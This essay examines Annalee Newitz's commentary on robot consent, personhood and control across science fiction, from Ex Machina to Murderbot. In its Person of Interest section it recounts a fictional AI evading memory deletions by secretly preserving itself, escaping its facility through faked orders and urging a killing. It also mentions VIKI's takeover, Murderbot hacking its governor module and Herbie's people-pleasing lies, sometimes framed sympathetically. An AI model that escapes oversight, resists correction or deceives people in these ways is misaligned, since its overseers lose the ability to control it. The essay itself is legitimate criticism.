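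A feminist could reply that it doesn't matter whether Ava is really a woman, because the men treat her as one. Newitz's fiction is compatible with both views. Newitz told Worthington that Paladin, the military robot in *Autonomous*, is enslaved and also "puzzled about his gender". Paladin's human partner, Eliasz, starts to think of the robot as female after learning that its human brain came from a woman.

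If Nathan decided Ava's gender, he may also have decided what she is willing to do. Philosophers writing about consent have mostly started with simpler machines than Ava. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, starts from the common view that sex is permissible only with valid consent. Robots, like animals, lack the mental capacity to give it, yet most people see nothing wrong with sex with robots, and Eskens asks whether that intuition can be defended. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, is more concerned with relations between men and women, and argues against building realistic female robots that can refuse sex so that their users can act out a rape.

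Nathan's robots are a different case because they have minds. His recordings show earlier models screaming to get out, and someone who can't leave can't freely consent, even if she understands what she is being asked. Penny objects that such stories prompt viewers to decide whether a robot is sentient enough for her rape to count as a crime, and compares this to the judgments men still make about women.

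Newitz has dealt with consent mostly in *Autonomous*. They told Lightspeed in 2017 that autonomy, for the novel's robots, is "more like a password or a key" rather than a program. It gives a robot root access, or administrator-level control, to its own mind, so that it can examine and change what other people put there. A robot without autonomy might consent sincerely, but its owner could have programmed it to do so. The novel's human lovers are also unequal. Jack, a drug pirate, takes in and sleeps with Threezed, a man in indentured servitude. When Recursor.TV asked whether the strange power dynamic was deliberate, Newitz said it was, adding that some people find the couple cute. Newitz had been thinking of Octavia Butler, whose novels show what slavery does to owners as well as slaves.

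By this standard, escaping Nathan's house is only part of what Ava needs. The film never shows whether she can change the wishes he gave her, and she leaves looking more like the woman he designed than she did in her cell.

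## Machine personhood and human control

### Asimov's laws

In Newitz's novel *Autonomous*, a free robot can examine and change what other people have put in its mind. Isaac Asimov's robots can't, because their makers build the Three Laws of Robotics into their brains. "Liar!", a story in *I, Robot*, shows the harm this can do. A robot named Herbie can read minds, so it knows when the truth would hurt someone's feelings. Because the First Law forbids it to harm people, it tells them what they want to hear. Susan Calvin, a psychologist who studies robots, believes one of these lies and is humiliated. She then asks Herbie a question that will hurt someone whether it answers or stays silent, and Herbie goes mad.

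Newitz returned to the laws in February 2024, when they and Anders were guests on the DAIR Institute's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which Bender and Hanna host. They called the laws "a recipe for enslavement" and said that every story in *I, Robot* is about a disaster caused by trusting them. That is an overstatement, since in "Robbie", the first story, a robot nursemaid saves a child's life, and in most of the others the humans work out what has gone wrong and fix it. During the recording a listener pointed out that, according to Asimov's memoirs, he wrote the laws because he wanted to write puzzles rather than more tired plots about machines taking over the world.

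Newitz's account of the 2004 film needs some revision if those plots were already tired in the 1940s. In 2018 they attributed its evil robots to a fear that has become more common now that real robots work in factories and drive cars. But writers were frightening people with robots long before real ones existed. The film is also closer to Asimov than Newitz allows. Its central computer, VIKI, seizes power because it concludes that the laws require it to protect humanity from itself. In "The Evitable Conflict", the book's last story, the machines that run the world economy reach much the same conclusion and quietly take charge, and Calvin approves. The film even has a robot hero, Sonny, who can disobey the laws.

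Newitz is more convincing about who writes the rules. They recalled *RoboCop* (1987), in which a cyborg policeman has a secret extra law to protect executives of the corporation that made him. In the film, the law stops him from arresting them, which has much the same effect. A manufacturer that can make its machines obey humans can also make them serve the company, possibly without the public ever finding out.

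Anders added that the laws require a robot clever enough to weigh complicated exceptions, yet give its own life hardly any weight, which is cruel if the robot is a person. Asimov later remarked that the laws match what people expect of any tool, which should be safe, do its job and last. Those priorities are reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but they become a problem when a tool becomes a person, particularly if its maker doesn't want to notice.

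### Finch and the Machine

Harold Finch built the Machine, an AI in *Person of Interest*. In the Ars Technica essay *Person of Interest left us with a fascinating new way of looking at AI*, published the day after the final episode in June 2016, Newitz argues that Finch has created a life form and is stunting its growth. He has given the Machine so many safety mechanisms that it "literally cannot remember who it is from one day to the next". Root, the hacker who wants to free it, calls it "she" and describes its intense feelings of loss and betrayal. Newitz writes that Root wants it to become an adult. Root is an awkward ally, since she also thinks that most humans run on "bad code" and doesn't care how many she has to kill.

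io9 followed the series closely, and its recaps, now on Gizmodo without bylines, give the details behind the essay's charge. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* explains that Finch noticed the Machine developing an identity and feelings for him, and programmed it to delete its memories every night. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, it came back 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the numbers the government considered relevant. "You killed it every night," Root tells Finch. To get round the deletions, the Machine set up a company and hired staff online. It printed out its encrypted memories each night, and the staff typed them back in the next day without knowing what they were.

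The recap treats this as proof of a survival instinct and therefore of life. It would be weaker evidence in a real machine, because keeping records helps any system finish a long task. Newitz's reading of the series is well supported, however. In Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, the show's creator, Jonathan Nolan, says that Finch "made a life but he turned it back into a machine".

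Finch still has a good case for caution. The Machine can watch almost everyone, and he couldn't know in advance what it would do with that power. He made it a closed system that gives out only numbers, to protect innocent people. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* describes what happens without such limits. The rival AI, Samaritan, marks people as "deviant" for looking at pornography or criticising the government, and begins by drawing up a list of deviants to kill.

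Even the Machine is alarming once it is free. Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* describes how it uses Root to tell Control, a senior intelligence official, not to question its judgements. Later that season, it apparently wants Finch's team to kill a corrupt congressman to keep Samaritan from coming online. Finch refuses, and Samaritan comes online. The Machine's prediction was correct, but a careful designer would still worry about a machine that wants people killed because of its predictions.

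All this justifies the closed system much better than it justifies the nightly deletion. The Machine could have kept other people's secrets without losing its own memories. Finch erased them because its growing sense of self frightened him, and he only taught it to hide things from him. The recap of the Control episode even suggests that the repeated erasures may have made it conscious. His other attempt at control led to the death of his business partner, Ingram. When Finch found that Ingram was using the Machine's discarded numbers to save ordinary people, he wrote a script to cut him off. Ingram's own number came up soon afterwards, but nobody saw it, and a car bomb killed him.

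In Gizmodo's *The best hour of science fiction television I've watched in forever*, the Machine escapes by faking the emails, phone calls and orders needed to move its servers out of a government facility. Finch has always insisted that it is just a machine, but he smiles like a proud parent. Newitz's essay expresses the hope that people will make surveillance and machine learning "tools for justice, rather than conformity and oppression", which is puzzling because a life form shouldn't be anybody's tool. The Machine's behavior after its escape helps resolve this. It keeps sending Finch numbers when it could stop, which makes it more like a colleague. "Tools" is still the right word for real surveillance systems, which have not chosen to help anyone.

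Other critics pay more attention to the people under surveillance. Reason's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* reads the series as a warning against letting government sacrifice liberty for security. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* argues that the series fetishizes the data mining and surveillance that help its heroes rescue victims, though it doesn't find the show's portrayal of being watched cheerful. Focusing on the Machine's freedom can make it easy to overlook the people being watched. They never agreed to let the Machine watch them, and after it escapes, no one can make it stop.

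### Westworld's repair rooms

Nolan went on to create *Westworld* with Lisa Joy, in which the owners again control their machines by erasing their memories. Guests regularly rape, beat or murder the hosts, and HistoryNet's *Westworld, HBO, premiered October 2016* calls the memory wipes merciful. The wipes spare a host the memory of an attack, but they also prevent her from recognising her attacker when he returns the next day.

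Newitz was struck by the rooms where these repairs take place. The hosts there are naked, and technicians walk some of them through their routines while others are "horrifically tortured". Anders had just said that seeing a robot lose its skin or casing on screen is partly body horror and partly like watching someone being stripped. Newitz replied that *Westworld* puts both "front and center".

The Week's *HBO's Westworld will make you question your own humanity* sees only horror in the first of these scenes, in which Dolores sits injured and naked in a grey laboratory while a fly walks across her open eye. "It is not a sexy scene," the review says. That seems right about this scene, since her blankness would put most viewers off. Newitz's remark fits the repair rooms as a whole better. The technicians there have the power over the hosts' bodies that guests pay for, but they get it for free,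 and viewers can look at many attractive naked actors while disapproving of what they see.

Newitz also said it was very clear that such a park could exist only because the outside world was so bad, divided by class and with no regard for human life. This was partly a guess in the spring of 2018, because the series had shown little of that world. The third season, in 2020, moved there and partly confirmed the guess. In it, a company uses an enormous AI to predict how people's lives will go and to limit their chances accordingly, so poor humans follow scripts much as the hosts do.

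But the outside world may not explain the guests' cruelty. Slant Magazine observes that guests in both white and black hats indulge themselves. Perhaps many people would behave this way wherever they faced no consequences. A fairer society would probably have fewer people rich enough to visit the park, which supports Newitz's view, but those who did visit might be just as vicious.

### Data and Murderbot

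The hosts pass easily for ordinary people, but Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, does not. In the 2018 conversation with Newitz, Anders said that Data seems alive but is missing something crucial, especially in the early episodes, and that people instinctively fear anyone who seems not quite right. Newitz saw the same trait more kindly. They think writers now often use robots to explore what it is like not to be neurotypical, that is, to have a mind that doesn't work the way most people expect. Data can't read or send emotional cues, and his story is about learning how.

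Newitz's other example was Murderbot, the part-biological security robot that narrates Martha Wells's *All Systems Red*. Newitz said Murderbot is plainly a person but dislikes emotional connection with people "for a lot of good reasons", partly because they have used it as a machine and abused it.

Murderbot is a better example than Data because it doesn't want to be human. Data spends much of the series wishing he were, so the story keeps treating his difference as a defect. But Newitz attributes Murderbot's behaviour both to the kind of mind it has and to the way its owners treated it, and only the effects of abuse are an injury it might recover from. The comparison is also risky because people already accuse autistic people of being robotic, and a robot character could easily confirm the insult. Wells avoids this by letting Murderbot tell the story, so the reader knows how much it feels.

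Newitz and Anders discussed the 2025 television series in *Murderbot and the Stories that Heal Us*. Anders talked about Murderbot's social awkwardness and discomfort with eye contact, while Newitz was more interested in what it does with its freedom. Newitz said the obvious plot for a robot that gains free will is a murderous rampage. Murderbot instead hacks the module that controls it and downloads every episode of the soap opera *Sanctuary Moon*, deleting information about how to operate spaceships to make room. It then borrows lines from the soap to calm frightened people. The scientists it protects ask about an obscure subplot to check whether it is really watching the programme, and its indignant speech about how the writers betrayed a character convinces them.

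Newitz asked who benefits from calling such a robot a killer. They answered that corporations do, because they want people to see robots as evil or stupid machines so that the robots never get their freedom. This fits the series well, though the argument is easier to accept because Wells gave her robot such harmless tastes. Murderbot is still a heavily armed stranger whom nobody controls, and the scientists are sensible to hesitate. Newitz compared the change in robot stories to what Anne Rice's novels did for vampires, giving them inner lives and moral doubts, although Rice's vampires still drank blood.

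### Tests for telling humans from machines

The question about *Sanctuary Moon* is a more convincing test for a mind than most of the official tests in science fiction. In their 2024 episode on the Turing test, Newitz called all of the official ones "extremely sus". They had never understood the Voight-Kampff test in *Blade Runner*, in which an examiner describes a tortoise lying on its back in the desert and asks why the person being tested isn't helping it. Newitz said that plenty of humans would walk past, and asked what the right answer was.

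In the film, the examiner uses equipment to monitor the eye for involuntary signs of emotion, which replicants are supposed to lack. The subject's answers matter less than these reactions. Newitz's complaint still applies, though, because some humans also react weakly. Philip K. Dick raised this problem in the novel the film is based on, where the police worry that certain psychiatric patients would fail the test and be killed as androids. Anders liked the test because it is so weird, and she preferred a nonsensical test to one presented as making sense.

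Bender thought the people giving the tests were the ones who kept failing, by "imagining minds that aren't there". Her example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It mostly turned what people typed into questions, and some of them felt it understood them. Bender said they had forgotten that they were supplying the meaning themselves. When Newitz asked what we should test AI for instead, Bender said people should build it for specific uses and test how well it works for them. That is good advice for a hospital buying software, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a machine can suffer. Films mostly show people making the opposite mistake and overlooking a mind that is there.

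A humanlike appearance makes this mistake more likely. Savage Minds' *Artificially Intelligent, Genuinely a Person* (2017) observes that, in the popular imagination, the Turing test has changed from whether a machine can fool you over the phone to whether it can fool you in person. It argues that assuming a being as intelligent as us should also look like us is self-centred. Most of the robots Newitz sympathises with do look like us. The Machine is a useful exception because it has no face and, for a long time, had no voice.

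The 1989 *Star Trek* episode "The Measure of a Man" suggested a way of managing without a test. A judge has to decide whether the android Data may refuse to let a scientist take him apart. She admits she doesn't know whether he has a soul, and rules that he has the freedom to choose. That ruling is easy to accept when it covers one android whom everybody likes, but it would be much harder to accept when a company is running millions of copies of a program.

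### Asking an AI what it thinks

In 2018, Newitz suggested asking the AI questions such as where it saw its role in the world and whether it would like equal pay. "I bet we'll get a pretty good answer," they said. That would have been much better for the hosts, whose technicians question them constantly without caring what they want.

Anyone can now put these questions to a chatbot and get a fluent answer, but that answer is hard to interpret. Chatbots learn from human writing, including a century of robot stories, and their developers then train them further in how to talk about themselves. Whether a chatbot says it is content or longs to be free, it may have learned to say so. Murderbot also borrows its lines, but the audience can hear its thoughts and so knows when it means them.

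Some of Newitz's later remarks make it harder to treat what a machine says as evidence of personhood. In 2024, Newitz and Anders compared AI with dogs, which people began to use as hunting assistants and then bred as they pleased. Newitz predicted that AI systems would be treated as friends and assistants but "trained to know their place". A machine with that training would presumably report that it liked its job. In 2026, Newitz suggested to Madrigal and Sloan that language models may be so good at language because language "is no big deal", and that something else makes humans special. If so, an eloquent reply is poor evidence that a machine is a person.

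Newitz also told them that ancient civilisations that left writing are often harder to understand than those that didn't, because kings had the money and power to have things written down. A chatbot's description of itself has a similar weakness, since the company that sells the chatbot also shaped the description.

*Person of Interest* raises a similar difficulty. When Control asks the Machine what it wants, Root answers for it, and io9's recap leaves open how much of the answer is Root's own. The company full of typists is better evidence of what the Machine wants, because the Machine went to a lot of trouble to set it up. Researchers could also compare a real model's answers with its behavior, and check whether the answers change when they reword the question. Consistent answers would be stronger evidence than a single reply, though they still wouldn't show that the model felt anything.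 Newitz's proposal is a good corrective to the assumption that every AI will be a killer or a seductress, but we need a good deal more to learn what an AI is like.

Newitz is not inclined to take today's chatbots at their word. They described themself to Madrigal and Sloan as "a ruthless anthropomorphizer", and admitted that this is something of a flaw in a science writer. They could feel compassion for the microphone in front of them, which so many people had breathed on, but saw much less of a person in ChatGPT. Although only ChatGPT can reply, pretending that the microphone has feelings is harmless, because nobody is selling it as a companion. Newitz also said that the technology was just doing "sentence completion or whatever". That badly understates what models could do by 2026, although being good at difficult work doesn't show that a model has feelings.

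Newitz was firmer in saying that AI has a body. People think of a chatbot as a disembodied voice, they said, but its body is the data centre, usually in a poorer region that bears the environmental harm. When Sloan objected that a model's real landscape is language and that it doesn't care where its servers are, Newitz told him to "stop denying that it has a body."

Newitz is right that the servers exist and that it matters who lives next to them. But in 2018 Newitz was drawn to a different idea about bodies, from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. She thinks that if machines ever become conscious, it will be through moving around in the world, as babies learn by handling things. A data centre doesn't move or handle anything, so by Breazeal's standard it is still a brain in a box, like HAL.

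In 2024, Newitz did not think we had to worry yet about AI suffering as a dog would, but added that maybe we should be concerned. In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic was banning "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, though it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

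In the 2026 interview, Madrigal described people in San Francisco who hope to feed a model everything humans have ever written and have it work out what humans are. This worried Newitz, who called it a way of avoiding democracy. Newitz wanted freedom for trans people and public transport that works, and said no AI was going to explain that to anyone. "Actually just talk to us," they said. "Ask us what we want."
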